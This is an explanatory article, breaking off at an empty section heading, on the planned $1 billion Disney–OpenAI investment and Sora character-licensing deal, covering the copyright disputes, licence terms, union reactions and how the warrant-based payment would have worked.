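# The collapse of Disney's $1 billion investment and licensing deal with OpenAI

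## Disney, OpenAI and Sora before December 2025

The Disney–OpenAI deal was a plan for the Walt Disney Company to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and to license more than 200 Disney characters to Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The deal never took effect. OpenAI launched Sora as a phone app on 30 September 2025, and by early October Disney had written to demand that OpenAI keep Disney's characters out of it. On 11 December the two companies announced an agreement under which Disney would grant a three-year licence and buy shares in OpenAI once they had negotiated the full contracts. Disney changed chief executives on 18 March 2026. On 24 March OpenAI said it was closing Sora, and Disney withdrew without investing, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in TheWrap's *RIP Sora*. OpenAI had not yet released the licensed Disney characters to Sora's users, as the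 law firm Bird Marella (2026) noted. The app shut on 26 April.

### From a typed prompt to a social app

Sora generated short videos from written descriptions, called prompts. A prompt could be as brief as "a guy does a backflip", one of OpenAI's own examples, or as long as a page of notes on lenses, light and camera movement for five seconds of video of a dragon in flight. The model generated every frame, so the user didn't have to film or draw anything.

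OpenAI used the name Sora for two rather different products. It previewed the first Sora model in February 2024 and released it that December. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) describes a website where paying ChatGPT subscribers could make clips of up to 20 seconds and use a storyboard to control what happened at each point. The basic subscription allowed up to 50 videos a month at low resolution. OpenAI admitted that the model often got physics wrong and that the company was still trying to make the technology affordable. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*, some people in Hollywood wondered at first whether the tool could be used in production, but the videos lacked the polish that films and television need.

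Disney signed up for the second product. OpenAI's launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (30 September 2025), presented a new model, Sora 2, which added speech and sound effects and showed the movement of objects more accurately. If a basketball player missed a shot in an older model's video, the ball might jump to the hoop anyway, whereas in Sora 2 it would bounce off the backboard.

The larger change was the app around the model. It worked like TikTok, with a feed of short clips, except that the model generated every clip. Users could remix each other's videos. They could also record their face and voice once, then insert themselves, or friends who agreed, into any scene. OpenAI called these recordings "cameos" at launch and later renamed them "characters", though the feature was unrelated to Disney's characters. The app was free and launched by invitation on iPhones in the United States and Canada.

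Each new video used compute, the AI chips and computing time needed to train and run models. OpenAI warned at launch that its generous allowances for free use depended on how much compute it had, and its only disclosed plan for income was to let people pay for an extra video when demand exceeded supply. It also intended to offer Sora 2 through its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models for a fee. Under the December plan, Disney was to become a large API customer.

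### The opt-out dispute

When OpenAI launched the Sora app, studios' and other copyright owners' characters could appear in its videos unless the owners objected. The Wall Street Journal had reported this opt-out rule the day before the launch. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, warned in The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (2025) that OpenAI was opening itself up to lawsuits "in particular cases".

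Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported on launch day that users had tight control over their own likeness, while copyright owners had to ask for removal. According to TheWrap, a studio could not opt out its whole catalogue at once and had to send requests one by one.

The Sora app reached the top of Apple's App Store within days of its launch and filled up with characters that OpenAI had no licence to use. An early trend was fake police bodycam footage in which SpongeBob SquarePants swore at an officer during a traffic stop and then sped off. Within a day, the technology site 404 Media found videos showing SpongeBob as a Nazi and Pikachu as a criminal. Warner Bros. Discovery told OpenAI that characters from *Rick and Morty* were getting past its filters.

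Disney told OpenAI to exclude all Disney-owned material and rejected the premise of OpenAI's opt-out rule. Its letter argued that unauthorised copying was infringement and that Disney was "not required to 'opt out'" to keep its rights. BusinessWorld's *Hollywood talent agency CAA says OpenAI’s Sora poses risk to creators’ rights* carries a slightly different account from Reuters, in which people familiar with the matter said that Disney had opted out. Both accounts may well describe the same demand, with Reuters' sources using OpenAI's term for it. The wording mattered to Disney's lawyers because a company that opts out partly accepts that it needed to do so.

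OpenAI made concessions on Friday 3 October, three days after the launch. Sam Altman, its co-founder and chief executive, made two promises in a short blog post, *Sora update #1*. The first was that rights holders would get "more granular control" over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule for people's likenesses, and could refuse altogether. Press reports came to describe this as a switch from opt-out to opt-in, but Altman's wording was looser, and he warned that some videos would get past the controls.

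His second promise was to try sharing some of the revenue from video generation with rights holders who wanted their characters in the app. Users were making far more videos than OpenAI had expected, many of them for tiny audiences, and he said the company would "have to somehow make money for video generation". He claimed that many rights holders were excited about "interactive fan fiction". OpenAI was therefore publicly looking for studios willing to license their characters ten weeks before the Disney announcement.

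The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, was not satisfied. In its *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), dated 6 October, chairman Charles Rivkin said that OpenAI, not the rights holders, was responsible for preventing infringement, and called for "immediate and decisive action". Disney is a member of the association, according to the trade publication IBC. The new filters also missed some copyrighted material. After OpenAI added them, TheWrap's reporter quickly got Sora to generate a dancing Godzilla, and then a flight through something like the Death Star trench from Disney's Star Wars franchise, with TIE Fighters in pursuit.

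### Disney's lawsuits and warning letters

By the time Sora 2 appeared, Disney had spent months fighting other AI companies over the same issue. On 11 June 2025, Disney and Universal became the first major studios to sue a generative AI company when they jointly sued Midjourney, which sells subscriptions to an AI image generator.

In their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), Disney and Universal called Midjourney's service a "virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies. A subscriber who asked for Darth Vader in a particular setting got a high-quality, downloadable picture of him. The studios said they had asked Midjourney to stop before they sued, and that the company, which by their account made $300 million in 2024, had ignored them.

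They also argued that Midjourney could easily stop by refusing prompts that asked for their characters or by screening the finished images. They said it already blocked some violence and nudity, and that rival services had copyright filters. These are one side's allegations, but they show that months before its deal with OpenAI, Disney wanted an AI company to ask permission first and filter whatever the owner had not allowed.

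In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, alleging large-scale piracy. Disney also sent a cease-and-desist letter (a formal demand to stop or face legal action) to Character.AI, whose users build chatbots with the personalities of real or fictional figures. Reports differ on when Disney sent the letter. MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025) is dated 18 September, while Axios' *Scoop* (2025), published on 30 September, placed the letter in the previous week.

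In that complaint, Disney invoked trademark law as well as copyright, arguing that the chatbots misled people into thinking Disney had approved them. It also cited a report by two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, which had found Character.AI chatbots engaging in "grooming and sexual exploitation" in conversations with accounts registered to children. Character.AI removed the Disney characters and said it hoped to work with rights holders in future. Relations evidently recovered, and a year later Disney hired Character.AI's chief, Karandeep Anand, as its chief technology officer (Lang, 2026, *Disney Appoints AI Evangelist Karandeep Anand As CTO*).

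Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter on Wednesday 10 December 2025, the day before the OpenAI announcement, according to Axios' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google, alleging copyright infringement* (2025), which drew on a copy of the letter. Fortune dated it to the same day as the deal. Disney accused Google of using its works to train and develop AI models without payment, and of distributing the results through widely used products, including YouTube. Disney said it had raised the matter for months and Google had done nothing. The letter came from David Singer, a lawyer whose name also heads the Midjourney complaint, and it repeated an argument from that case, that the means to prevent infringement existed and Google's competitors were using them. Google replied that it trained on public data from the open web and already gave copyright owners tools to control their content.

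### Why Disney sued some AI companies and licensed to another

Disney's demand to Google on Wednesday was consistent with its partnership with OpenAI on Thursday, because a copyright lets its owner either refuse permission or charge for it. Disney has long sold such permission to other businesses. The Midjourney complaint cited a colouring book of Marvel heroes and a *Shrek* video game to argue that only the owners may build a business around such characters.

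In the autumn of 2025, legal experts quoted by The Spokesman-Review suggested that Hollywood's loud objections to Sora might be a way to push OpenAI into licensing agreements. A company has little reason to pay for material it can safely use without permission. Lawsuits and warning letters make unlicensed use riskier, which raises the price of a license.

AI companies have a technical reason to make such deals. Roytburg (2025), in *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood*, interviewed Matthew Sag, who teaches copyright law at Emory University and calls it the "Snoopy problem". Powerful image and video models memorise some of their training data, and famous characters pose a particular risk because copyright protects the character itself as well as any particular drawing of it. A picture of Snoopy in an entirely new pose can therefore still infringe. In Sag's view,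 a company can either filter prompts and results aggressively or pay the owner.

A licence to one AI company also helps Disney in legal disputes with others. Sag thought the OpenAI deal was "very bad" for Midjourney because it set up a responsible way of doing business that a court could compare with Midjourney's conduct. AI companies often claim fair use, the rule in American law that permits some copying without permission. Courts weighing that defence consider, among other things, whether the copying harms the market for the original. A licence from Disney to a large AI company is evidence that there is a market for licensing its work to AI companies.

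Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, explained the deal on CNBC the day it was announced. He said that Disney had gone after companies that did not honour its intellectual property, and that OpenAI had agreed to a licence fee and safeguards, whereas talks with Google had failed to "bear fruit" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘Creativity is the new productivity’*). Iger may have been describing Disney's original plan or explaining its actions in hindsight.

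Iger was promoting a deal that day, but the earlier record mostly supports what he said. In its letter, Disney accused OpenAI of infringement, as it had accused Midjourney in the complaint. Steven Stein, an entertainment lawyer who spoke to TheWrap in October, thought Sora 2's videos did what the studios had sued Midjourney for. On the public record, OpenAI's conduct at launch was hardly better than Midjourney's, but unlike Midjourney, it backed down within days and offered to pay.

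Character.AI fits the pattern less well, because a fee would not have resolved Disney's complaint about chatbots and children. That is one reason any licence also had to include controls on what users could make. Iger also had motives other than enforcement. He told CNBC that Disney would "rather participate" in the growth of AI than watch it happen and be disrupted by it, and that it had long wanted user-made videos on its streaming service, Disney+. He compared the deal with Disney's decision in 2005 to license its shows to iTunes.

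### Iger, Altman and D'Amaro

Iger played a large part in the deal, and TheWrap described him as a champion of the partnership. He had run Disney for nearly two decades over two spells, and he first met Altman in 2022, while retired between the two. Altman gave him what Iger called "a bit of a road map" of where OpenAI was heading. Iger returned to Disney later that year. By December 2025, according to Iger, everything Altman had predicted had come true, sooner than either man expected.

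Iger was also about to leave. Disney (2026) announced on 3 February that Josh D'Amaro would succeed him, and Munis (2026) reported in *Today's Bob Iger's last day leading Disney* that the handover took place at the annual shareholders' meeting on 18 March. Iger was to stay on as an adviser and board member until the end of the year. D'Amaro, 54, had spent 28 years at the company and came from its largest division, which runs the theme parks, hotels and cruise ships and brought in $36 billion of Disney's $94.4 billion revenue in the 2025 financial year. He had some experience of lending Disney's characters to a technology company, since he managed the work with Epic Games on a Disney universe inside the video game *Fortnite*.

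In the February announcement, Iger cited the "groundbreaking" partnership with OpenAI as one reason for his confidence in Disney's future. Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced it was closing Sora.

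## What the character licence allowed and excluded

Most of what the public knows about the licence comes from Disney and OpenAI's (2025) joint press release of 11 December, and from Iger's remarks to CNBC that day and to investors in February. The companies still had to negotiate the full contracts. Both had briefed the actors' union SAG-AFTRA before the announcement, but in January its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, still had not seen the complete agreement, according to *SAG-AFTRA National Executive Director Duncan Crabtree-Ireland Comments on Disney Open AI Deal* (Rowland, 2026).

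The licence was to last three years. Sora's users would be able to make short videos with more than 200 "animated, masked and creature characters" from Disney brands including Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, along with the characters' costumes, props, vehicles and settings. TheWrap's *Bob Iger Insists $1 Billion OpenAI Deal Is Not a Threat* reported that Iger told CNBC these would be 30-second videos, not "shorts or movies". Fans would be able to watch and share them, and Disney would stream a selection on Disney+. ChatGPT's image generator, ChatGPT Images, would make stills from the same material. The companies expected both tools to start generating the characters in early 2026.

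The press release named 26 characters, including Mickey Mouse, Stitch, Cinderella, Groot and Yoda, and said more would come from eight films, such as *Frozen* and *Toy Story*. Some outlets later put the total at 250. That number comes from Iger, who mentioned "about 250 of our characters" on a 2 February investor call, according to the transcript of Disney's *Q1 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). In December he had said about 200. Both figures are roughly consistent with "more than 200", and the list may have grown during the negotiations.

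### One year of exclusivity

The press release did not mention any period in which Disney would grant no similar licence to another AI company. Iger told CNBC that only one of the three years was exclusive, and that Disney could then make similar deals with OpenAI's rivals, according to Storyboard18's *Disney–OpenAI partnership grants one year of exclusivity before opening doors to rivals* (2025). The Decoder's *Disney invests $1 billion to bring characters to Sora* also gave the period as about a year. DeepLearning.AI's *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* instead described a "3-year exclusive agreement", which is almost certainly a mistake, since Iger gave the shorter period.

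It is unclear when the year was to begin. If it ran from the announcement, part of it would have passed before any user could make a licensed video. Either way, the arrangement suited Disney, which could try out one partner and then offer the same characters to others, perhaps even to Google, if Google agreed to pay.

### Faces, masks and voices

The main exclusion, of performers' likenesses and voices, is in the press release: "The agreement does not include any talent likenesses or voices." Disney owns the character Luke Skywalker but not the face of Mark Hamill, who played him. The law firm Adams and Reese read the sentence as a deliberate separation of character rights from performers' rights, and expected later AI licences to copy it. The firm noted that voice cloning is legally sensitive, as are rights of publicity, which let people control the commercial use of their identity.

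The companies offered Luke, Han Solo, Leia and Captain America in "animated or illustrated versions". A fan could therefore ask for a cartoon Luke with a lightsaber, but not for a lifelike video of the young Mark Hamill. It is less clear whether a fan could have asked for a drawing of Luke that closely resembled Hamill. Comic-book artists have often drawn him that way, and such a drawing is both an illustrated version of the character and a likeness of the actor. The press release included no test for how close the resemblance could be.

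Darth Vader's mask hides the actor's face, so TheWrap's *Unions Raise Flag on Disney-OpenAI Deal’s Infringement Concerns* listed him, with Spider-Man, among the characters the licence allowed. The press release was slightly less clear, because it put Vader in the same "animated or illustrated" list as Luke Skywalker. The licence probably allowed a lifelike Vader, since "masked" characters were a separate category, but the wording leaves some doubt.

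In the phrase "talent likenesses or voices", the word "talent" might apply to both nouns, which would exclude James Earl Jones's voice as Vader but perhaps not an imitation of it. On CNBC, Iger ruled out "character voices" altogether. By that account, Vader could not have had his familiar voice, but it is unclear whether he could have spoken in another. Sora 2 generated speech, so users would have run into this problem very quickly.

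The licence may have allowed fans to appear beside characters such as Stitch. Sora already let users insert their own recorded faces into videos, and a fan is not "talent" in the ordinary sense. Altman told CNBC that he imagined personalised lightsaber scenes and birthday videos from Buzz Lightyear, which The Decoder took to mean that users could put themselves in the scene. C21Media's *Disney strikes deal with OpenAI to bring 200 characters* included a Sora image of a surfer and Stitch, so someone evidently considered it acceptable to show a human figure next to a licensed character.

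Iger made this less clear in February, when he described videos of characters "that do not include a human voice or face". If that phrase described the videos, fans could not have appeared in them. TheWrap's *Bob Iger Explains How Sora’s AI Videos Using IP Will Work* applied it to the characters. That reading is more likely, because the other would have ruled out the lightsaber scene that Altman had promoted while sitting beside Iger.

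Reports also conflict about training, in which a model learns from existing images and video. Bleeding Cool reported Disney's position that OpenAI could not train its models on Disney's properties. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* described an agreement that let OpenAI train Sora to produce the characters. The press release did not address the point. The ban is more plausible because it came from Disney, and the other version may just be loose wording. OpenAI probably did not need more training anyway, since its model had already produced an unlicensed Star Wars scene in October. OpenAI may have been able to launch the Disney characters by doing little more than relaxing its copyright filters for the names on the list.

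### Fan videos on Disney+

David Karnovsky, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked Iger on the February call how Disney would choose and use the AI videos. Iger replied that Disney could show videos made with Sora "in a curated form" on Disney+, which he said would jump-start short video on the service. Disney's sports service, ESPN, already had a similar feature, and Iger had watched short and user-made videos grow on YouTube. He also hoped that subscribers would eventually make videos with Sora inside Disney+.

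The December announcement had committed Disney only to showing a selection of fan videos, though it also mentioned unspecified "new experiences" for subscribers. Engadget's *Disney's deal with OpenAI is about controlling the future of copyright* noted that Disney could apparently show as many or as few of the videos as it liked. That discretion mattered for a family service because someone at Disney could reject a clip before subscribers saw it, whereas the Sora app depended mostly on filters.

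Iger had no date for launching the feature on Disney+. According to TheWrap, the company was still working through technical details, and he imagined the feature would arrive "sometime in fiscal 2026", a year that ended around the start of October. Karnovsky also asked whether a growing supply of AI videos would affect demand for Disney's new and old programmes, and Iger didn't think it would.

The companies did not say in the press release who would own a fan's video. They said fans could view and share the videos, and Iger said Disney could use them, but neither right requires ownership. A licence permits use without transferring ownership, so Disney would have kept its copyright in the characters. Even a fan who owned part of a Stitch video could therefore not have sold it freely. The companies also announced no payment for fans whose videos Disney chose to stream.

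### The promised safeguards

OpenAI committed to "age-appropriate policies and other reasonable controls across the service". The companies jointly promised to prevent illegal or harmful videos, respect other owners' content, and respect people's control over their own voice and likeness. These promises are so general that OpenAI could have claimed to be keeping most of them already.

According to Axios' *Disney comes to Sora* (2025), the two companies set up a joint steering committee to monitor what users made for breaches of a "voluminous brand appendix". This document described situations in which Disney did not want its characters to appear. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* cites a New York Times report that the limits included bans on sex, drugs, alcohol and encounters with other companies' characters. Altman confirmed that Disney could also adjust the rules over time, according to The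 Decoder.

Engadget described this control as the main benefit of the deal for Disney. It argued that Disney could demand a say in how OpenAI ran its product because OpenAI was unprofitable and under pressure from competitors. Google's parent company was worth more than $3 trillion and would have had little reason to agree. The argument is speculative, but it fits Iger's account of his failed talks with Google.

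OpenAI would still have had to enforce the rules, and its record was poor. The app required consent for likenesses, but users generated videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission, and OpenAI expressed regret and strengthened its controls (Combs, 2025, *What Disney and OpenAI's Sora deal means for Mickey Mouse*). The company also paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained of racist and offensive clips. OpenAI watermarked every video as AI-generated, but within days of Sora 2's debut people could buy apps that removed the watermark.

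A steering committee could have spotted patterns and asked for better filters, but it could hardly have checked every video before a user saved it and posted it elsewhere. Iger nevertheless told CNBC that there was "nothing for us to be concerned about from a consumer perspective", which was too confident given the events of the previous ten weeks.

### The unions' objections

The Writers Guild of America responded on the day of the announcement with a letter to members, published as Writers Guild of America East's *WGA on Disney-Sora Licensing Deal* (2025). The leaders of the guild's eastern and western branches accused OpenAI and other companies of stealing "vast libraries" of studio-owned work, much of it written by guild members, to train their systems. They welcomed Disney's letter to Google, but said that the OpenAI deal "appears to sanction its theft of our work". They planned to use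 the annual AI meetings that the studios had agreed to in the guild's 2023 contract to ask Disney how far fans' videos would draw on members' writing.

Iger had said on CNBC that morning that the deal was no threat to creators and that it "honors them and respects them", in part because OpenAI would pay a licence fee. This is a weak reply to the writers, because the fee would go to Disney and Iger did not promise them any of it. A ban on training with Disney's material, if the contract had one, would not have helped much either, since the guild was complaining about training it believed had already happened.

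SAG-AFTRA responded more mildly, understandably, since the licence excluded faces and voices, which its members most wanted to protect. In a statement reprinted in Gizmodo's *Hollywood’s Labor Unions Respond to Disney’s Dystopian New AI Deal*, the union acknowledged that Disney and OpenAI had each approached it with assurances, and it described "months of frank discussions" with OpenAI. It promised to monitor the deal closely, backed Disney's complaint against Google, and called Google's safeguards inadequate.

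A reporter later asked Crabtree-Ireland whether the deal was disconcerting, encouraging or in need of further study, and he said it was all three. He was encouraged that the companies had evidently listened to the union. But he wondered why Disney would want such a deal before the courts had settled the copyright cases, though he said the timing "could be smart". Iger's assurance that the licence excluded names, likenesses and voices met the union's main demand. His only real answer on the timing was his general argument for taking part in AI's growth.

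The British performers' union Equity was asking thousands of members whether they would refuse digital scans on set. Cathy Sweet, its head of TV and film, said the deal showed "exactly why our members are fighting for AI protections", according to the BBC's *Creative industries 'incredibly worried' about OpenAI-Disney deal*. She also spoke of "recorded material" being sold on, but the published terms covered characters and their surroundings and did not mention footage of actors.

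The Animation Guild, which represents many of the artists behind the characters, objected to the deal in an open letter transcribed by Cartoon Brew. It said that its members had never been paid for the licensing of characters they created, and would get nothing from the AI videos either. It asked whether Disney would pay those artists, or the users who made popular clips. It also argued that generative AI was too unpredictable for a brand Disney had guarded so closely, no matter how strong the safeguards.

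Cartoon Brew pointed out that the terms protected actors better than animators. The companies could protect an actor by leaving out the actor's face and voice, but an animator's contribution is the character itself, including its shape, expressions and way of moving, which Disney was licensing. Iger's main assurance to creators therefore did nothing for animators. He also pointed to the fee, but the guild objected that its members never shared in such fees.

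The guild also asked what would happen to uploaded images of users' and their children's faces, especially if someone bought the studio. Iger said the service would be a safe environment and that Disney particularly wanted to reach younger audiences (Kennedy, 2025, *Disney CEO Bob Iger*), but he was talking mainly about what fans would see and make. Although the companies had promised to respect people's control over their likeness, the press release did not specify who would store the recordings or for how long.

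### Whether the licensed characters reached Sora

Most reports, like Bird Marella's, say that OpenAI never released the licensed characters. The February call is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, because Iger was discussing Disney+ when he gave no launch date. OpenAI could in principle have added the characters to the Sora app first, in the seven weeks before it announced the closure.

On the day of the shutdown, Deadline made a clip of Captain America in Sora. He was one of the 26 characters that Disney and OpenAI had named in December, so the feature may have launched without an announcement, but the clip does not prove it.

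People had been getting Disney characters out of Sora without a licence for months. In December, Sora often refused requests for them. Anyone who asked for Mickey Mouse got a warning about similarity to other companies' content, but some users got round it by rewording their prompts, as Combs reported. A Captain America clip from March shows that the model could draw him and that one prompt got past the filter, both of which were possible before Disney agreed to the deal.

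The licence covered clips of an animated or illustrated Captain America. A lifelike version with the face of Chris Evans, who played him in the films, would have fallen outside it even after a launch.

A fairer test would have repeated the same plain prompt many times with a dozen characters from Disney's list and a dozen from studios without a deal. If Sora had reliably made Disney's characters and refused the others, that would have been good evidence that OpenAI had put the licence into effect. Deadline's clip could also have come from a limited trial, or from filters that OpenAI had begun to loosen in preparation. An ordinary filter failure is the simpler explanation, because characters had been getting past Sora's filters since its first week.

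## How Disney and OpenAI were to pay each other

Under the December plan, Disney would pay OpenAI $1 billion for shares and would also pay to use its API and ChatGPT. OpenAI would pay Disney for the use of Disney's characters. No money changed hands.

Disney's $1 billion investment is the only payment between the two companies with a published figure. In their joint press release, they said that Disney would receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a fixed price, and that it would become "a major customer of OpenAI". They did not say how many shares the warrants covered or how much Disney would spend as a customer, and they did not mention a licence fee.

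### Disney's $1 billion for OpenAI shares

The companies did not disclose the valuation at which Disney would invest, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI nabs $1B investment from Disney as part of character licensing deal* (2025) pointed out. Five days later, Ghaffary and Buckley, in *OpenAI deal to license Disney characters is entirely in stock*, reported for Bloomberg that Disney had agreed to buy at OpenAI's current valuation of $500 billion. Disney's share of the company would therefore have been:

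$1 billion ÷ $500 billion = 0.002, or 0.2%

If the $500 billion did not yet include Disney's money, the sum is 1 ÷ 501, which still rounds to 0.2%.

Some of the coverage implied a much bigger holding. Consequence's *Disney Licenses Characters to OpenAI as Part of Billion-Dollar AI Investment* said that Disney had almost certainly just become one of OpenAI's largest minority owners. *Disney Partners With OpenAI on Billion Dollar Content Deal* (Symons, 2025) called Disney "a major shareholder". A holding of one five-hundredth hardly fits either description. Ghaffary and Buckley were more careful, calling the deal the largest equity investment that a major studio had made in a developer of AI models.

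Disney could easily afford the $1 billion investment. For the quarter that ended on 27 December, Disney (2026) reported $5.7 billion in cash and $2 billion spent on buying back its own shares.

According to TheWrap, Iger told CNBC that the stake was "a good investment for the company" and "a way in, of sorts", through which Disney could better understand AI's long-term effect on its business. He also wanted Disney to share in AI's growth, but the stake was rather small for that purpose. If OpenAI's shares had doubled in price, Disney would have gained $1 billion, about 1% of its revenue in the 2025 financial year. That would have offset little of any serious damage to its film and television business. The warrants would have increased Disney's share of any growth by an unknown amount.

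### What OpenAI was to pay for the characters

Reports conflict on how OpenAI would pay for the licence. On the day of the announcement, Iger said on CNBC that "there's a license fee associated with it". Most viewers probably took that to mean cash.

Soon afterwards, Martin Peers wrote in The Information's *OpenAI’s Mickey Mouse Deal* that Disney was presumably earning a fee, though the announcement didn't mention one. His colleague Sri Muppidi had heard that OpenAI would compensate Disney with warrants, on top of the shares Disney was buying. On 16 December Ghaffary and Buckley reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI would pay entirely in warrants, with no cash licensing fee. Both companies declined to comment.

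Three months later, on the day OpenAI announced Sora's closure, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) repeated that the deal was in warrants, not cash. Deadline, however, wrote that OpenAI was set to pay Disney. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* described compensation for uses of the characters at an undisclosed rate, which sounds more like a royalty.

Most of these accounts are compatible if OpenAI could pay its "fee" in warrants, since warrants have value and would count as payment for the licence. This also fits Iger's later description of the licence, on the February investor call, as "a three-year agreement that we are getting paid for", according to Disney's transcript. He again did not mention cash. Deadline's wording is also consistent with payment in either cash or warrants.

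The accounts contradict each other only if Iger meant a cash fee in addition to the warrants, in which case Bloomberg's sources were wrong. The reported rate for each use is harder to reconcile with the other accounts. The companies could have let Disney exercise more of its warrants as people made more videos, but nobody reported such a term, and the article that reported the rate was almost certainly wrong about the length of Disney's exclusivity.

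Payment in warrants alone is the most likely arrangement. Two news organisations reported it and neither Disney nor OpenAI denied it, although the reporters may have relied on the same sources. Iger also had a reason to say "fee", because he was explaining on television why the deal honoured creators, and "warrants" would have made a weaker case.

### How a warrant pays

The holder of a warrant uses it if the shares become worth more than the fixed price, and otherwise lets it lapse. At the moment of use, it is worth:

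payoff = number of shares × max(share price − fixed price, 0)

The "max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets, so the payoff is never less than zero.

This hypothetical example uses invented numbers. OpenAI's shares are worth $100 each, and OpenAI gives Disney warrants to buy 2 million of them at $100. The alternative is a cash fee of $60 million. The table also includes warrants with a fixed price of one cent.

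| Hypothetical share price | Payoff, fixed price $100 | Payoff, fixed price $0.01 | Cash fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 60% to $160 | $120 million | about $320 million | $60 million |
| Stays at $100 | $0 | about $200 million | $60 million |
| Falls 40% to $60 | $0 | about $120 million | $60 million |

With a fixed price of $100, Disney would do better with the warrants than with the fee only if the share price rose by more than 30%, since a gain of $30 on each of 2 million shares equals the $60 million fee. The warrants would pay twice as much as the fee if the shares rose 60%, and nothing if the shares stayed flat or fell.

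At a fixed price of one cent, Disney would pay $20,000 for shares worth $200 million on the first day, so OpenAI would in effect be giving them away. Such a warrant loses value when the share price falls, but it becomes worthless only if the shares do. OpenAI would normally grant far fewer warrants on those terms. About 600,000 would match the $60 million fee at the starting price.

The formula gives a warrant's value only at the moment Disney uses it. A warrant with a fixed price of $100 has some value on the day OpenAI issues it, even though using it immediately would gain Disney nothing, because the shares may rise before it expires. The warrant is worth more the longer Disney can wait to use it and the more the share price fluctuates. Iger could therefore truthfully say that OpenAI was paying Disney, even before anyone knew whether the warrants would produce a profit.

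A warrant holder normally has to pay cash for the shares. In the hypothetical 60% rise, Disney would pay OpenAI another $200 million for shares worth $320 million. Some warrants let the holder skip the payment and receive shares worth the gain instead. Either way, Disney might have had to wait to sell its shares because OpenAI was a private company.

Neither company published the actual number of shares, the fixed price or the vesting terms (conditions a holder must meet before using a warrant, such as waiting a year or launching a product). The Information reported that OpenAI would grant the warrants at its $500 billion valuation. If so, Disney's warrants were like those in the $100 column and gave it no immediate profit. Peers concluded that Disney's payment for the licence depended on OpenAI's valuation rising.

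Disney's gain depended on the price of each OpenAI share. Selling new shares to investors also raises a company's total valuation, but Disney would have earned nothing from that increase if the price per share stayed the same.

The number of shares the warrants covered is the most important missing detail, because without it outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was offering a generous or a token price for the characters. To pay out $1 billion after a 60% rise in the share price, the warrants would have needed to cover about $1.7 billion of shares at the starting price, or a third of 1% of OpenAI. Warrants covering a tenth as many shares would have paid $100 million after the same rise.

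### Disney as a customer

Disney was also to buy OpenAI's products. It planned to use the API to build "new products, tools, and experiences", including for Disney+, and to give ChatGPT to its employees. Ghaffary and Buckley wrote that this would instantly make Disney one of OpenAI's best-known customers. Symons said Disney would be the biggest to date, but neither company published a figure to support this.

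On CNBC, Iger sounded less definite than the press release. He said Disney would have future opportunities to become a customer of OpenAI, including by licensing its technology, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Bob Iger says Disney’s $1 billion deal with OpenAI is an ‘opportunity’* (2025). The two statements may differ only in emphasis, since Disney could have settled on the general plan without having chosen products or agreed on prices.

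On the February call, Iger said Disney wanted AI to help with creative work, improve efficiency, and bring the company closer to its customers, which he called "connectivity". ChatGPT for employees fits the efficiency aim, and new features on Disney+ fit the connectivity aim.

The cost of the Disney+ features could have been hard to predict. OpenAI generally charges API customers by usage, and video takes a lot of compute. If Disney had let subscribers make Sora videos inside Disney+, as Iger hoped, and had paid ordinary API rates, it would have paid OpenAI for every clip they made, including clips of Disney's own characters. The companies may well have planned a discount or some other arrangement.

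### The criticism of the price

Several commentators thought Disney had made a bad bargain. According to Symons, Karl Haller, a partner at IBM who leads its consumer-industry centre, wrote on LinkedIn that Disney would receive "Negative $1 billion" for its characters. Haller thought Disney should have been collecting a large licence fee instead of putting its own money into OpenAI. Peers thought the deal was great for OpenAI but not so good for Disney, and asked what Disney would gain besides the risk that a user would make an offensive video.

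Haller's figure is wrong as a measure of cost, because Disney would have received shares for its $1 billion. If OpenAI was fairly valued at $500 billion, those shares would at first have been worth what Disney paid for them. Disney would have been paying OpenAI to take the characters only to the extent that the shares were overpriced. If other investors were willing to pay more, the right to buy at that price was a benefit to Disney.

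A better reason for concern is that, if Bloomberg's sources were right, all the cash in the plan was to flow from Disney to OpenAI: $1 billion for shares, an unknown amount for the API and ChatGPT, and perhaps more later to exercise the warrants. OpenAI would pay with rights to its own shares, which it could issue without spending cash. Chang and Kuo noted in *OpenAI swaps equity for Disney IP to enhance Sora* that this eased the pressure on OpenAI's cash, and Consequence wrote that OpenAI's need for money was probably one reason for the deal's odd structure.

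Sherwood News' *OpenAI won’t pay a dime in cash for its 3-year licensing deal* called it "very abnormal" for Disney to license its characters without a cash payment, and put Disney's licensing revenue at more than $10 billion in the 2025 financial year. That total includes television and film distribution, so merchandise licensing is a closer comparison. It brought in $1.14 billion in the last quarter of 2025 alone, according to Disney's filing.

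According to the same filing, some of Disney's licences carry fixed payments or minimum guarantees, while others pay only according to the licensee's sales. A minimum guarantee would have brought Disney money even if Sora had failed. Disney seemed to be in a good position to ask for one, since Altman told CNBC that demand for its characters was "sort-of off the charts" (Fortune, 2025).

MediaPost later cited the Los Angeles Times as saying that Google could pay a studio such as Disney around $40 million for the right to generate AI content from a single character. At that rate, a cash deal for the 200 characters on Disney's list would have cost $8 billion. The true figure would surely have been lower, because few of the characters are as valuable as Mickey Mouse and a buyer of 200 would expect a discount. Google had not paid the $40 million, but the figure suggests that an AI company might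 consider paying large sums in cash.

### Whether shares aligned the two companies' interests

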